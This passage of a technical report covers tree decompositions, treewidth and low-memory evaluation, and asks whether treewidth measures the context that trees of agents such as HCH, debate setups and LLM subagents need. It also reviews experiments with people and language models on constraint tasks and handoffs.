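Bodlaender and colleagues use a similar method for any computation in XALP. A worker guesses the state of another worker in the middle of the computation. Some of the new workers assume that this state leads to acceptance and check that the original claim then holds, while others check the assumption. Each part has at most two thirds of the steps, so every branch needs only O(log n) + f(k) splits.

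Shallow trees also allow fast parallel algorithms. With enough processors, an algorithm can process all bags at the same depth at once, so the number of rounds is proportional to log n rather than to the number of bags.

### One machine walking through the tree

A single machine with O(log n) bits of memory can decide the properties in Courcelle's theorem without guessing. Michael Elberfeld, Andreas Jakoby and Till Tantau proved this in 2010 and gave a version of Bodlaender's algorithm that finds the decomposition within the same memory limit. *Existential Second-Order Logic Over Graphs* (2014) uses their theorem to show that certain problems need only logarithmic memory on graphs of bounded treewidth, where an older proof gave polynomial time.

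The reason is that the number of boundary classes is fixed. When the machine walks through a balanced decomposition, it must store a bounded number of classes at each level. With 32 classes, one class takes 5 bits, so storing one for each of 40 levels takes 200 bits. *On the complexity of computing Strahler numbers* (2025) notes that circuits of logarithmic depth can also simulate the tree automata used in the theorem.

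If a message has b bits and the tree has h levels, this way of walking through the tree takes about h · b bits of memory, or about log² n when h and b are both around log n. Researchers long considered it plausible that no method could do much better, and according to *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026), they hoped to use this problem to prove that logarithmic memory is weaker than polynomial time.

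James Cook and Ian Mertz found a way to use the same memory at every level. Suppose a machine needs the product of two answers x and y, but its only free registers already contain numbers a and b that it must not lose. It can add an answer to a register and later subtract it again. The product then follows from

(a + x)(b + y) − (a + x)b − a(b + y) + ab = xy.

With a = 7, b = 5, x = 2 and y = 3, the left side is 72 − 45 − 56 + 35 = 6. The machine can build other functions from sums of products. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) gives the memory needed as O(c · b + h · log(c · b)) bits for a tree whose nodes each have at most c children. If c is 2 and both h and b are 1,000, this is about 13,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, compared with a million for the ordinary method.

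The machine recomputes the same answers many times, so this method does not run in polynomial time. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method that uses O(log n) bits of ordinary memory and O((log n)^(1+ε)) bits that already hold other data and must be restored at the end. All these methods still need enough memory to hold one message, so they do not help if the message is a table with d^k entries.

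### Sending a table or asking again

A real machine cannot guess the right values, so to solve a constraint problem without tables, it has to try each combination of values for a bag in turn and solve the parts below again for each one. In a balanced decomposition built as above, each level adds at most k + 1 new variables, so the machine tries up to d^(k+1) combinations at each level. With O(log n) levels, this gives d^O(k log n) calls in total. The machine needs only O(k · log d · log n) bits of memory.

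Take a row of 1,000 bags with yes/no variables and width k = 10. Dynamic programming computes about two million table entries. If we instead balance the decomposition and recompute each answer whenever it is needed, we get 10 levels with up to 11 new values each. The machine then needs to store at most 110 values at a time, but it may check a bag at the bottom for 2^110 combinations, or about 10^33.

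One can choose between the two methods based on the width k. With yes/no variables, tables need only polynomial memory if k is less than log₂ n. If k is larger, repeated calls take at most 2^O(k²) steps, because log n is then at most k. *On space efficiency of algorithms working on structural decompositions of graphs* (Pilipczuk and Wrochna, 2015) credits this argument to Lokshtanov and others.

Repeated calls work better on graphs of small tree-depth. The tree-depth of a graph is the smallest possible height of a rooted forest on its vertices in which one end of every edge is an ancestor of the other. It is at least the pathwidth and at most about k · log n, where k is the treewidth and n is the number of vertices. To decide whether a graph of tree-depth t has a 3-colouring, a machine can colour the vertices from the top of the forest down and store only the colours on the current branch.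 This takes time 3^t times a polynomial in n, and O(t + log n) bits of memory.

Dominating set is harder to solve this way because a vertex that starts undominated may become dominated later. *A faster polynomial-space algorithm for Hamiltonian cycle parameterized by treedepth* (2026) identifies such changes of state as the main obstacle to replacing tables with branching. Algebraic methods overcome this obstacle for dominating set, again in time 3^t times a polynomial.

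Pilipczuk and Wrochna, building on work by Eric Allender and others, matched each measure of width to a type of guessing machine. All of these machines run in polynomial time, and 3-colouring at width s is complete for the problems they solve, if s is large enough compared with log n:

| Measure of width | Memory of the matching machine |
|---|---|
| Pathwidth s | O(s) bits, which it can read and write freely |
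| Treewidth s | O(s) bits as for pathwidth, and an unlimited stack of which it sees only the top |
| Tree-depth s | O(log n) bits, and a stack of height O(s) that it can read throughout but change only at the top |

A better trade-off between time and memory for path decompositions would therefore also give a better way to replace guessing in general. The best known methods either list all possible states, which takes a lot of memory, or use Savitch's halving, which takes a lot of time. Richard Lipton has called the lack of progress since Savitch "one of the biggest embarrassments of complexity theory".

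Pilipczuk and Wrochna considered a simpler problem, finding the longest sequence of symbols that occurs in the same order, possibly with gaps, in each of k strings of length n. The standard algorithm fills in a table with n^k entries, and the best improvement they knew lowered the memory only to about n^(k−1). They conjectured that no algorithm solves the problem in time n^f(k) and memory f(k) times a polynomial. If they are right, no algorithm for 3-colouring at pathwidth s runs in time 2^O(s) and memory 2^o(s), each times a polynomial, at least for savings with computable cutoffs. Since treewidth is never larger than pathwidth, this would also apply to tree decompositions.

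The conjecture extends to all XNLP-hard problems, and so to all XALP-hard ones. *The Parameterized Complexity of Problems on Outer k-Planar Graphs* (2026) reports that researchers consider the conjecture plausible because every known deterministic dynamic programming algorithm for these problems needs tables whose size is n raised to a power that grows with k.

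## Whether treewidth describes what a tree of bounded-context agents can solve

The workers in complexity-theoretic models follow fixed rules and make no mistakes. Factored cognition, which the research organisation Ought has tested in experiments, uses people or language models as the workers instead.

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised version called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has a limited time, say an hour, to answer a question, and can put other questions to a machine during that time. The machine immediately gives the answer that the same person would give in the same setup, with access to the same machine. The result is a tree of copies of one person. For example, someone trying to prove a conjecture might ask for proofs of three lemmas, and the copy given one of those lemmas might ask for proofs of two smaller ones. The tree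 ends only if the questions get easier further down.

Christiano proposed HCH as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement that AI systems could learn to approximate. Nobody knows which questions it could answer. One guess in the discussion of the proposal was that ten levels of people, each with one day to work and ten questions to ask, could start without calculus and work out general relativity, provided that messages could also point to earlier conversations. This would take about 1.1 billion days of work in total.

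Evan Hubinger proved in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) that HCH can solve every problem in EXPTIME, even if messages are short and no worker sees more than its own question and the answers it receives. The proof assumes that each worker can carry out any polynomial-time procedure. An earlier post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, notes that such results are only lower bounds, so the tree might solve even more. But complexity classes are a poor measure of what a real person can do. A person can solve a satisfiability problem with ten clauses, although satisfiability is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which takes only polynomial time.

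The forum author Dalcy argues in *When Are Results from Computational Complexity Not Too Coarse?* that complexity classes often ignore the structure that makes one input easier than another. Dalcy's main example is probabilistic inference, which is NP-hard in general but takes linear time on a chain, and treewidth explains the difference. Treewidth might likewise measure how much context a particular problem requires in factored cognition.

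### Bags as contexts

The parts of a tree decomposition match the parts of a tree of agents as follows:

| Tree decomposition | Tree of agents |
|---|---|
| Bag | What one agent has in view while working |
| Values of the separator's variables | Content of a question |
| Result for those values | Content of the answer |
| Width | Context that the busiest agent needs |

The theorems in the earlier sections are about the left column. The right column is an analogy, and matching it to the left is this report's proposal, not a published result.

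It does fit an idea of Rafael Harth, who has analysed factored cognition formally. Harth asked how solving a subproblem differs from making progress, since we learn something either way. He answered that a subproblem has a short solution, counting only the information that matters for the whole problem. An hour of thinking about a chess position produces many insights that nobody could summarise briefly. But the whole answer to how good it would be to move the bishop to e5 may be that the move is terrible.

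Harth compares this to three teams writing equal parts of a 900,000-line program. If the parts meet only at simple interfaces, which correspond to the separators, each team has little more to think about than if it were writing a separate 300,000-line program.

Harth's measure is closer to the number of boundary classes than to treewidth. Treewidth can greatly overestimate how much information a part has to pass on.

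### Thirty-one schools

Suppose 31 schools need timetables. One school is at the centre and shares a gym with each of two others. Each of those shares a gym with each of two schools further out, and so on, up to the 16 outermost schools. Each of the 30 gyms has four slots, and each slot goes to one of the two schools that share the gym. Every school also has 20 decisions of its own, so the problem has 740 variables.

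We can give each school a bag with its own 20 decisions and the four slots of each of its gyms. A school has at most three gyms, so the largest bags have 32 variables and the treewidth is at most 31. Two neighbouring bags share only the four slots of one gym, which can be divided in 16 ways.

One agent works on each school. The agent at the centre asks its neighbours questions such as "Can you and all the schools beyond you make timetables if you get slots 1 and 3?" To answer, a neighbour asks the agents at the next two schools about each of the 16 ways to divide the gyms it shares with them. If one school's needs fit on a page, each agent reads one page and at most 32 one-word answers, while the whole problem fills 31 pages.

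The number of calls depends on how the agents communicate:

| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| One question for each division, asked anew every time | 1,082,401 |
| The same questions, with answers stored and reused | 481 |
| One answer listing the result for all 16 divisions | 31 |

If the slots are interchangeable and an extra slot never hurts, the list shrinks to one number, the fewest slots a school needs from the gym it shares with its inner neighbour.

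Suppose one music teacher must visit every school, each in a different hour of a 40-hour week. The 31 visiting hours all constrain one another, so the treewidth is at least 30. It is at most 62, because we can add all 31 hours to every bag. The centre has two branches of 15 schools, and each branch could use any of about 40 billion sets of 15 hours. A list of the sets that work would be far too long for anyone to read, but a question about one set fits on one line.

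An agent that considers one combination of values at a time therefore needs context in proportion to the width, while the number of combinations grows exponentially with the width. A language model can read a thousand yes/no values, but no tree of models could make enough calls to try all 2^1000 combinations of them. In practice, the number of calls may become the limit long before the context does.

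### When small width is enough

A tree of agents can solve a constraint problem under these premises:

- Someone has written the question as variables and constraints.
- The agents have a tree decomposition of width k, and each knows its place in it.
- Each agent has room for the values and constraints of its bag, the question it received, and the answers it is comparing.
- Each agent always handles its own bag correctly.
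- Neighbouring agents understand the variables of their separator in the same way.
- The tree can make as many calls as the method needs.

Under these assumptions, the tree of agents provably finds the right answer, because the agents are carrying out dynamic programming and its proof of correctness doesn't depend on who does the steps.

Petcu and Faltings designed a method of this kind for software agents that share a constraint problem in *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization* (2005). The agents form a tree in which any two that share a constraint lie on the same branch. Each agent sends its parent a table of the best result its subtree can achieve for every combination of values higher in the tree that affects it. The number of messages is linear in the size of the problem, and the size of the largest message depends on the width of the arrangement. Some later variants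 for agents with too little memory send more messages, and others accept worse solutions.

The premise that an agent handles its bag correctly is strong. A single school with 20 decisions and ten options for each has 10^20 possible combinations. Small width only ensures that the agent needs few facts about other schools. The agent must still be good at making timetables or able to split the task further.

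### When small width is not needed

A tree of agents can also solve many problems of large treewidth, because agents can use the same shortcuts that make some of these problems easy, such as passing on linear equations instead of a table. But the agents need to notice that a shortcut exists, which the graph doesn't show.

Hubinger's proof gets around large width in a different way, by using an enormous tree. Its workers go backwards through a machine's steps, each asking about the step before its own, like the small-memory workers that check a polynomial-time computation. Each question names only a step and a position in memory, so even for 2^n steps its numbers need only about n bits.

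The constraint graph of this computation, with a vertex for each memory cell at each step, can contain a grid as wide as the memory. Its treewidth can therefore be very large even though the questions remain short. Short questions are enough because the machine is deterministic, so any two workers who get the same question give the same answer, and different branches never need to coordinate. But the number of calls is large, because without stored answers workers answer the same questions repeatedly.

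So small width is not necessary for a particular problem. But a method that has to work on every graph of treewidth k does need context in proportion to k, if FPT ≠ W[1]. The argument for this is new here, though it only combines known results:

1. Suppose each agent's context holds s bits, including its question. There are then at most about 2^s different questions.
2. If a computer can imitate the agent, it can answer each of these questions once and store the answers. This takes time 2^O(s), however large the original tree was.
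3. Suppose the agents can find a largest independent set on every graph of treewidth k, and that s grows more slowly than k, apart from a fixed multiple of log n for naming vertices. The computer then solves the problem in time 2^o(k) times a polynomial.
4. Molter's lower bound excludes such an algorithm if FPT ≠ W[1], at least for savings with computable cutoffs.

Conversely, context proportional to k + log n is enough to solve independent set, because an agent can try the combinations for its bag one at a time. So treewidth gives the context needed in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

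This lower bound doesn't apply if messages can contain pointers to other workers, as in a stronger version of HCH. A short message can then refer to an unlimited amount of material, so step 1 fails. Hubinger lists this version as able to solve any problem that an algorithm can solve.

### Questions that do not come as variables

Real questions rarely come as a list of variables and constraints. Someone who asks why a company is losing money doesn't know in advance which facts will matter. We can often translate such a question into variables, but treewidth is a property of the description, not the problem itself, so different translations can have very different treewidths, as the running total for an even sum showed.

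Harth's formal model starts from a set of statements rather than variables, and gives each statement a number for how hard it is for a given person to verify. An explanation of a statement s is a list of other statements together with the claim that they imply s. That claim is also a statement, so it has its own difficulty and may need its own explanation.

The model covers both HCH and debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. In Harth's idealised debate, one debater gives an answer and an explanation, and the opponent picks the statement in that explanation that seems hardest to defend. The first debater must explain that statement in turn or ask the judge to verify it. The judge only has to check the last statement.

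Harth proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a debater who makes only true statements can win exactly when the answer has a complete explanation. An explanation is complete if its statements can be explained in turn until, after finitely many levels, the judge can verify every remaining statement directly. The proof adds one level at a time. If every statement in an explanation has a complete explanation, so does the statement it explains, and the debater can defend whichever statement the opponent challenges.

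The limit on difficulty corresponds to the limit on bag size, because the judge must understand s₁ to sₙ and s together to verify that s₁ to sₙ imply s. Harth also points out that a statement's length does not show how complex it is, because it may use symbols defined elsewhere in the debate. Those definitions are part of the context, as the values on a separator are. But the model takes the difficulties as given, so it can't predict which questions have complete explanations. Treewidth can predict this, but only for questions that someone has already expressed in terms of variables.

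Counting boundary classes is a reasonable compromise. It requires only that we can say what a part is, how the rest might complete it, and when two versions of the part would lead to the same final answers. We can do this for a chapter of a book or a department of a company, although we can rarely compute the number of classes.

### Who finds the decomposition

The sufficiency theorem assumes the agents are given a decomposition, but in HCH they have to find one themselves, and no agent sees the whole problem. Finding a good decomposition is hard even for programs. Brafman and Domshlak (2006) describe how best to decompose a problem as a major open question in factored planning, which divides up the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

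This is also the main difference between debate and HCH in Harth's model. A perfect debater already knows the answer and can choose the clearest explanation, while a worker in HCH has to come up with one. For example, we can prove that there are infinitely many primes by showing how to construct a new prime from any finite set of them, but someone who doesn't know the proof might never think to ask whether such a construction exists. Suppose a statement has 10,000 possible explanations, only one of which is easy, and a worker can examine 100 of them at random. The worker has a 1% chance of finding the easy one.

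Harth suspects that finding good subquestions is most of the work and that it mostly can't be delegated. We ask better questions as we understand more, so each answer may increase our understanding by some proportion. If that proportion is 10%, thirty questions multiply understanding by 17, and three hundred multiply it by more than a trillion. A person with a hundred years can ask very many questions in sequence, each depending on the last, but a worker with one hour can't, even if every answer is perfect. The worker could ask someone else for a good next question, but would first have to explain everything learned so far.

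For formal problems of fixed treewidth, a tree of small-memory workers can find an optimal tree decomposition without any worker seeing the whole graph, although the tree of workers may be very large.

For other questions, Rohin Shah has suggested that size could make up for a lack of insight, since HCH could try many decompositions and keep those that work. He has in mind a tree of about 2^100 (10^30) people. Nobody would have to run such a tree directly. In iterated amplification, a training method Christiano proposed, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the previous version of the model. Each round adds a level, so after 99 perfect rounds the model would imitate a binary tree of that size.

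The weak point is the word "perfect". Harth notes that a trained model can imitate an exponentially large tree only if the same answers can be computed with far less work. If the tree works through 2^100 combinations and no shortcut exists, a model of ordinary size can learn only the answers to particular cases. Exponentially large trees are useful in proofs about HCH, but they are not evidence that a trained system could do the same work.

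### Knowledge spread over many facts

Steven Byrnes doubts that understanding has small separators. He compares a worker in factored cognition to someone who comes to a meeting, presents a report and leaves. If someone later suggests an idea that this person tried last week without success, nobody in the room knows that it was tried.

In Byrnes's view, a mind contains many small routines that stay inactive until a situation arises where they are relevant. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other knowledge is triggered by exceptions, such as file paths or calls to system libraries. Byrnes reports from experience in engineering teams that ten people designing a device have to keep explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlaps heavily. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and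 only someone who knows about both lasers and algorithms will see it.

When almost any fact might matter to any other, the graph is dense and its treewidth is large. Even problems with few constraints per person can be hard to separate. When scheduling meetings, for example, each person attends only a few, but usually no group of meetings is independent of all the others.

The objection can be partly answered if exceptions involve only two facts at a time, because a tree can then look for them systematically. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs, and a worker needs very little context to check one pair. The tree can also send later findings back to a worker and ask whether they change its report, much as the second pass in a junction tree carries information back to the leaves. But a systematic search doesn't work if twenty facts matter only in combination, because a thousand facts contain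 about 10^41 groups of twenty.

Harth also points out that a worker may discover something more important than the answer to its question and leave it out because nobody asked. This can't happen in a correct tree decomposition, since anything in a part that matters outside it passes through its separator. In an ordinary investigation, nobody can guarantee that the questions cover everything that will matter.

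The disagreement is partly about how real knowledge is structured. Dalcy suggests that nature may have low treewidth, which would explain why we can reason about it. Measurements of real networks give this mixed support, since molecules have small treewidth but social networks do not. We may also handle a problem well for reasons other than low treewidth, as one reply to Dalcy's post points out for satisfiability problems that are easy in practice. Nobody seems to have measured the separators in an expert's understanding of a field, so Byrnes's objection remains the most serious.

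Shared background knowledge has the opposite effect. Two lawyers can refer to a standard contract by name, while a layperson would have to read all twenty pages. If both sides of a separator already know a variable's value, we can remove that variable from every bag, just as observations simplify a Bayesian network. *Causal treewidth* formalizes a related effect for networks in which some variables are functions of others. According to *On the Definition and Computation of Causal Treewidth*, it is never greater than ordinary treewidth and can stay bounded when ordinary treewidth doesn't, even if we don't know what the functions are.

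The context a problem requires therefore depends on the agents as well as the problem. Treewidth can still describe it if we first remove whatever all the agents know, but the same problem will then have different treewidths for a team of novices and a team of experts. A message can't always supply the missing knowledge. Harth observes that some skills take many examples to learn, so a worker with an hour can't acquire them from a short text.

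### Errors

Real agents make mistakes, and a tree has many places where a mistake can occur. If each of the 31 agents in the school example sends one list, and each list has a 99% chance of being right, there is a 73% chance that all of them are right. With a million separate calls, some answers will almost certainly be wrong.

A search makes this worse because it selects for false "yes" answers. Suppose a school can't make a timetable under any of the 16 ways to divide the gym it shares with its inner neighbour. The neighbour's agent asks about all 16, and each answer should be "no". If each has a 1% chance of being "yes" by mistake, the agent has a 15% chance of getting at least one false "yes" and then reporting success. The next agent further in also asks 16 times. If the errors are independent and nothing else prevents success, it has a 92% chance of getting at least one false "yes".

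John Wentworth has raised a similar worry about arguments in HCH. A worker far down the tree might send up a persuasive but wrong argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. Everyone above chooses what to pass on, and persuasive messages get passed on more often. In a very large tree, the message that reaches the top may be the most persuasive of an enormous number, even if every worker is honest.

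In constraint problems, some errors can be caught by requiring every "yes" to come with a solution. In the school example, each agent can keep its own timetable, and 31 further checks show whether all the timetables are valid and agree about the gyms. There is no such test for a persuasive argument about politics or strategy. A false "no" is harder to detect, because there is usually no short proof that a solution doesn't exist. Asking several agents the same question helps if their mistakes are independent. If five agents are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. But the workers in HCH are copies of one person, so they are likely to make the same mistake.

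## Experiments with people and language models

The theorems describe what a tree of agents needs if every agent works correctly. They don't establish whether real people and models do worse as treewidth grows. A person or model might fail on a problem with low treewidth because it is long, or solve one with high treewidth by noticing a shortcut.

### People choosing activities

In *Tractable Cognition* (2003), the psychologist Iris van Rooij proposed that the mind can compute only functions that are fixed-parameter tractable for some parameters that are small in practice. This relaxed the usual requirement in cognitive science that the functions the mind computes be computable in polynomial time.

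In *The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems*, Reichman, Lieder and colleagues (2023) tested whether treewidth is such a parameter. Each participant helped a fictional person choose among 24 activities to achieve 24 goals, such as getting fit or earning more money. Every activity achieved four goals, and four activities achieved each goal. The graph has a vertex for each activity and each goal, and an edge between each activity and every goal it achieves, much like the graph that joins clauses to their variables.

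The researchers made 20 such graphs, all with 48 vertices and 96 edges, with treewidths from 5 to 14. They made most of them by randomly reconnecting more and more of the edges in graphs of treewidth 5 or 6. Each participant saw one graph, and about 30 people worked on each graph. In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the drawn edges with lists of goals, to check whether graphs of high treewidth were hard only because their drawings were cluttered.

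| Task | People recruited | Correlation of treewidth with share of optimal answers | Correlation of treewidth with average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goals with the fewest activities | 655 | −0.59 | −0.44 |
| Most goals with five activities | 545 | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| All goals with the fewest activities, shown as lists | 600 | −0.76 | −0.60 |

In the first experiment, over 90% of participants found an optimal answer on the graph of treewidth 5, but only about 30% did on the graph of treewidth 14. Treewidth explained 45% of the variation between graphs in that experiment and 20% in the second. All the correlations in the table are statistically significant except −0.44, which narrowly misses the usual threshold. Treewidth had no significant effect on how long people took or, in the first two experiments, on how difficult they found the task.

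Treewidth itself may not have caused the difference. Reconnecting edges at random also shortens the paths between vertices and makes the graph harder to cut in two, and measures of these properties predicted performance about as well. In the first experiment, the average distance between vertices had a correlation of 0.65 with the share of optimal answers, slightly stronger than treewidth's. In the second, the number of ways to build up an optimal answer one activity at a time had a correlation of 0.73. Treewidth was the best predictor of optimal answers only in the third experiment, and there by a small margin. These explanations are hard to separate with only 20 graphs.

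Reichman and colleagues doubt that people compute tree decompositions. They suggest that simple strategies, such as repeatedly picking the activity that achieves the most remaining goals, work better on graphs that resemble trees. The experiments tested individuals who could see the whole problem, not groups in which each person sees only part of it.

Ordinary software shows a similar effect. *Identifying hard native instances for the maximum independent set problem* (2025) changed graphs' edges at random while keeping their density fixed, and found that greater treewidth alone could slow the commercial solver CPLEX. When density also varied, the solver became faster again at very high treewidths, which occur mostly in dense graphs.

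### Showing a model one bag at a time

*An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACONIC, the most direct use of tree decompositions with language models. In a small example, an agent must arrange two meetings for Alice, one with Bob and one with Charlie. Alice and Charlie are free in the morning and the afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. If the agent puts Charlie in the afternoon, Bob's meeting becomes impossible. ACONIC turns the possible times into yes/no variables and the rules about the meetings into constraints.

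The main test used SATBench, a collection of logic puzzles that come with both a story and the satisfiability formula behind it. ACONIC works as follows:

1. Draw the constraint graph of the formula and compute a tree decomposition with ordinary software.
2. Find a violated clause and a bag that contains its variables.
3. Show the model the clauses of that bag, and let it change the values of variables.
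4. Repeat until every clause holds or the budget runs out.

In the comparison condition, the model saw all the clauses in every round. Restricting it to one bag raised the share of puzzles solved from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama-3-70B and from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers tested on half of the puzzles. The models tended to fail on puzzles with both high treewidth and many bags, and ACONIC moved the boundary between success and failure towards larger puzzles.

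This differs from dynamic programming on a tree decomposition because one model holds the whole assignment, and no part of the tree passes on which separator values would work. A change that repairs one bag can therefore break a clause in another. The model also never has to keep track of the whole problem, because a program checks the entire formula for violated clauses.

The gain might come simply from showing the model fewer clauses at a time. Zhou and colleagues report no control for this, such as showing the model a random set of clauses of the same size that includes the violated one. Both conditions also included the story, which describes the same constraints in words, so ACONIC may have directed the model's attention more than it limited the model's information.

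Their other comparisons suggest that the benefit is mostly in cost. Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model proposes several next steps and continues from the most promising ones, solved 34.8% of the puzzles with Llama, against ACONIC's 36.5%. On a smaller sample chosen to cover many combinations of treewidth and number of bags, the results were:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Average tokens |
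|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning with all clauses | 21.95% | 24,179 |
| Divide and conquer | 21.95% | 129,201 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 26.82% | 209,976 |
| ACONIC | 29.27% | 19,247 |

These percentages correspond to 9, 9, 11 and 12 puzzles out of 41, so the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Token use differed much more, with Tree of Thoughts using about eleven times as many tokens as ACONIC.

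The other test was Spider, where a model translates questions into database queries. Here the vertices are tables, and an edge joins two tables if one refers to the other. A question about singers and concerts may need a third table that the question does not mention, which records who sang where. ACONIC showed the model one group of tables at a time and had it write part of the query for each group. Accuracy was 56.09%, compared with 50.68% for Tree of Thoughts. But ACONIC also removed irrelevant tables and used a separate step to merge and correct the parts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decomposition.

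Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that neither task needs a language model once someone has written down its structure. A constraint solver can solve the puzzles directly, and a simple path search can find which tables to connect. The method would be more useful for problems that people can express only partly as constraints.

The models are also old. *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, reports that four newer models scored between 80% and 98% on SATBench. The scores are not directly comparable, because ACONIC required a full assignment, while the benchmark normally asks only whether a solution exists. Still, decomposition has little room left to improve results on these puzzles.

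### What makes a problem hard for a single model

Hong and colleagues asked whether the constraint graph can predict which problems a model will get wrong. To get the graph, they had a language model describe the problem's variables and constraints in a formal notation, which a program then turned into a graph. This was more reliable than asking the model for the graph directly, and it raised the share of correct graphs from 68% to 92.5% on puzzles about finding a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every vertex once. A tree of agents that has to write its own constraints would have the same difficulty getting them right.

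They then trained predictors on seven sets of problems and four models. Given a random correct response and a random incorrect one, the best existing method rated the correct one more likely to succeed 69% of the time. A predictor based on 41 simple features of the graph reached 70%, and a neural network that processed the whole graph reached 73%. The graph therefore contains some useful information, but the 41 features did not include treewidth, so the study does not show whether treewidth would help.

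Treewidth would miss the difference in difficulty between two puzzles that share the same clues but ask different questions. Seven golfers finish in some order. Amy is last, Ana third from last and Eve third, while Eli finishes ahead of Dan, Dan ahead of Ada, and Ada ahead of Mel. The model Qwen3.5-9B was right all ten times when asked who finished last, and wrong all ten times when asked who finished second to last. Both puzzles have the same treewidth because their constraints are identical, but one clue answers the first question directly, while finding the answer to the second, Mel, requires combining all the clues.

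Models can also fail on long problems that have the smallest possible width. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) asked models to find paths in graphs that were chains of up to 1,536 steps. A chain has treewidth 1, yet accuracy fell as the chains got longer, and limits on answer length did not explain the drop. Agents that each handled a short stretch of the chain would avoid this problem, at least if they passed on their results correctly.

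Size alone doesn't explain the failures either. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that some of the easier families of logic problems had larger instances. Tseitin formulas were among the harder families, although they express parity constraints that Gaussian elimination solves quickly at any treewidth. A problem with a fast solution method may therefore still be hard for a model that does not use that method.

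A test of treewidth would also have to control how often each answer is correct. Random satisfiability formulas with few clauses per variable nearly always have a solution, while those with many nearly always have none. A model that always answers "satisfiable" would therefore score very well on formulas with few clauses and very badly on those with many. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) found this kind of distortion in ordinary accuracy scores. It also found that models did not report more search steps around 4.26 clauses per variable, where formulas are hardest for ordinary solvers.

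### Splitting work where one result passes

By 2026, researchers were testing how to divide long tasks among several instances of a model. *Global Coherence* (2026) argues that treewidth, rather than the number of agents, determines how much computation exact joint reasoning requires. Its argument relies on known theorems, including Marx's bound, which assumes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The experiments below measure other quantities.

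In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) represent a completed task as a graph with one vertex for each step the agent took. An edge joins an earlier step to a later one if forgetting the earlier step would make the later action noticeably worse. A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects the graph. Yuan and colleagues prove that the pieces left after removing all the bridges form a tree, with the bridges as its edges. Each piece can go to a separate agent, and each bridge carries one earlier result to another agent.

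They also prove that this never increases the total amount of context the agents read. Suppose a task has 100 steps of equal length, and at each step the agent rereads everything before it. The agent then reads 0 + 1 + ... + 99 = 4,950 units. If a bridge divides the task in half, each half takes 1,225 units, and carrying the shared result between them adds at most 50, for a total of at most 2,500.

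This decomposition is much coarser than a tree decomposition. A cycle of 1,000 steps has no bridges, so it stays in one piece, although its treewidth is only 2. The size of the largest piece is an upper bound on the dependency graph's treewidth, but it can be far too high. The theorem is also about the total amount of reading, whereas treewidth limits how much any one agent must hold at a time.

In practice, nobody knows the graph until the task is over, so an agent has to predict the bridges. A system that creates new agents only at predicted bridges gave these scores with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

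| Benchmark | One agent | Split at predicted bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Writing a code repository | 48.7 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 71.8 |

A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed a similar pattern. Yuan and colleagues examined the recorded steps and concluded that the coding tasks had fewer bridges, which would explain why splitting did not help there. This fits the idea that a task's structure limits what delegation can achieve, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results.

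Deeper trees did worse on the everyday tasks, where the score fell from 71.8 to 66.4 when agents could create further agents, and to 63.2 with one more level. This is weak evidence against the deep trees of factored cognition, because these tasks had fewer than three bridges on average, and there was little left to divide at the lower levels.

### What a handoff costs

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. A single agent becomes less reliable as its context fills. A series of fresh agents avoids this, but each handoff between them can lose information. Anchan and Sen measure both effects by the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so that they can add the losses from separate steps.

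Suppose each step adds k tokens to the context, each extra token adds λ to the loss, a handoff note has s tokens, and a handoff costs h. If a fresh agent takes over after every step, then at step t the single agent has k(t − 1) − s more tokens in its context than the fresh one. Adding up the extra losses over L steps and subtracting the cost of the L − 1 handoffs shows that the fresh agents do better when

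L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

In their illustration, k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, so handing off after every step is worthwhile for tasks of 22 steps or more. Giving each agent several steps is even better. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which is between four and five here.

They tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, which had to keep the running balance of an account. Some entries cancelled or released an earlier amount, three to twelve entries back, and gave only its reference number. As the context grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 36,000, the single agent's error rate per step rose from 2.7% to 71%. The divided version gave each agent five entries and a short note from its predecessor. The table shows how often the final balance was exactly right, over 100 accounts of each length:

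| Entries | One agent | Five entries per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Under a slightly different criterion, the model predicted the divided version's success rates to within nine percentage points, using only measurements from single agents and separate handoff tests. However, Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after all the runs had finished, and they tested no accounts near the predicted turning point of ten entries.

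This experiment varies the length of the account but keeps the width almost fixed. Entries refer back at most twelve places, so a note with the balance and the last twelve amounts, labelled by their reference numbers, contains everything a later agent can need. These values act as a separator. Letting entries refer back 50 places in an account of the same length would come much closer to testing the effect of width. Anchan and Sen also varied the length of the notes, and longer notes lost less information, but the amount of information the next agent needed stayed the same.

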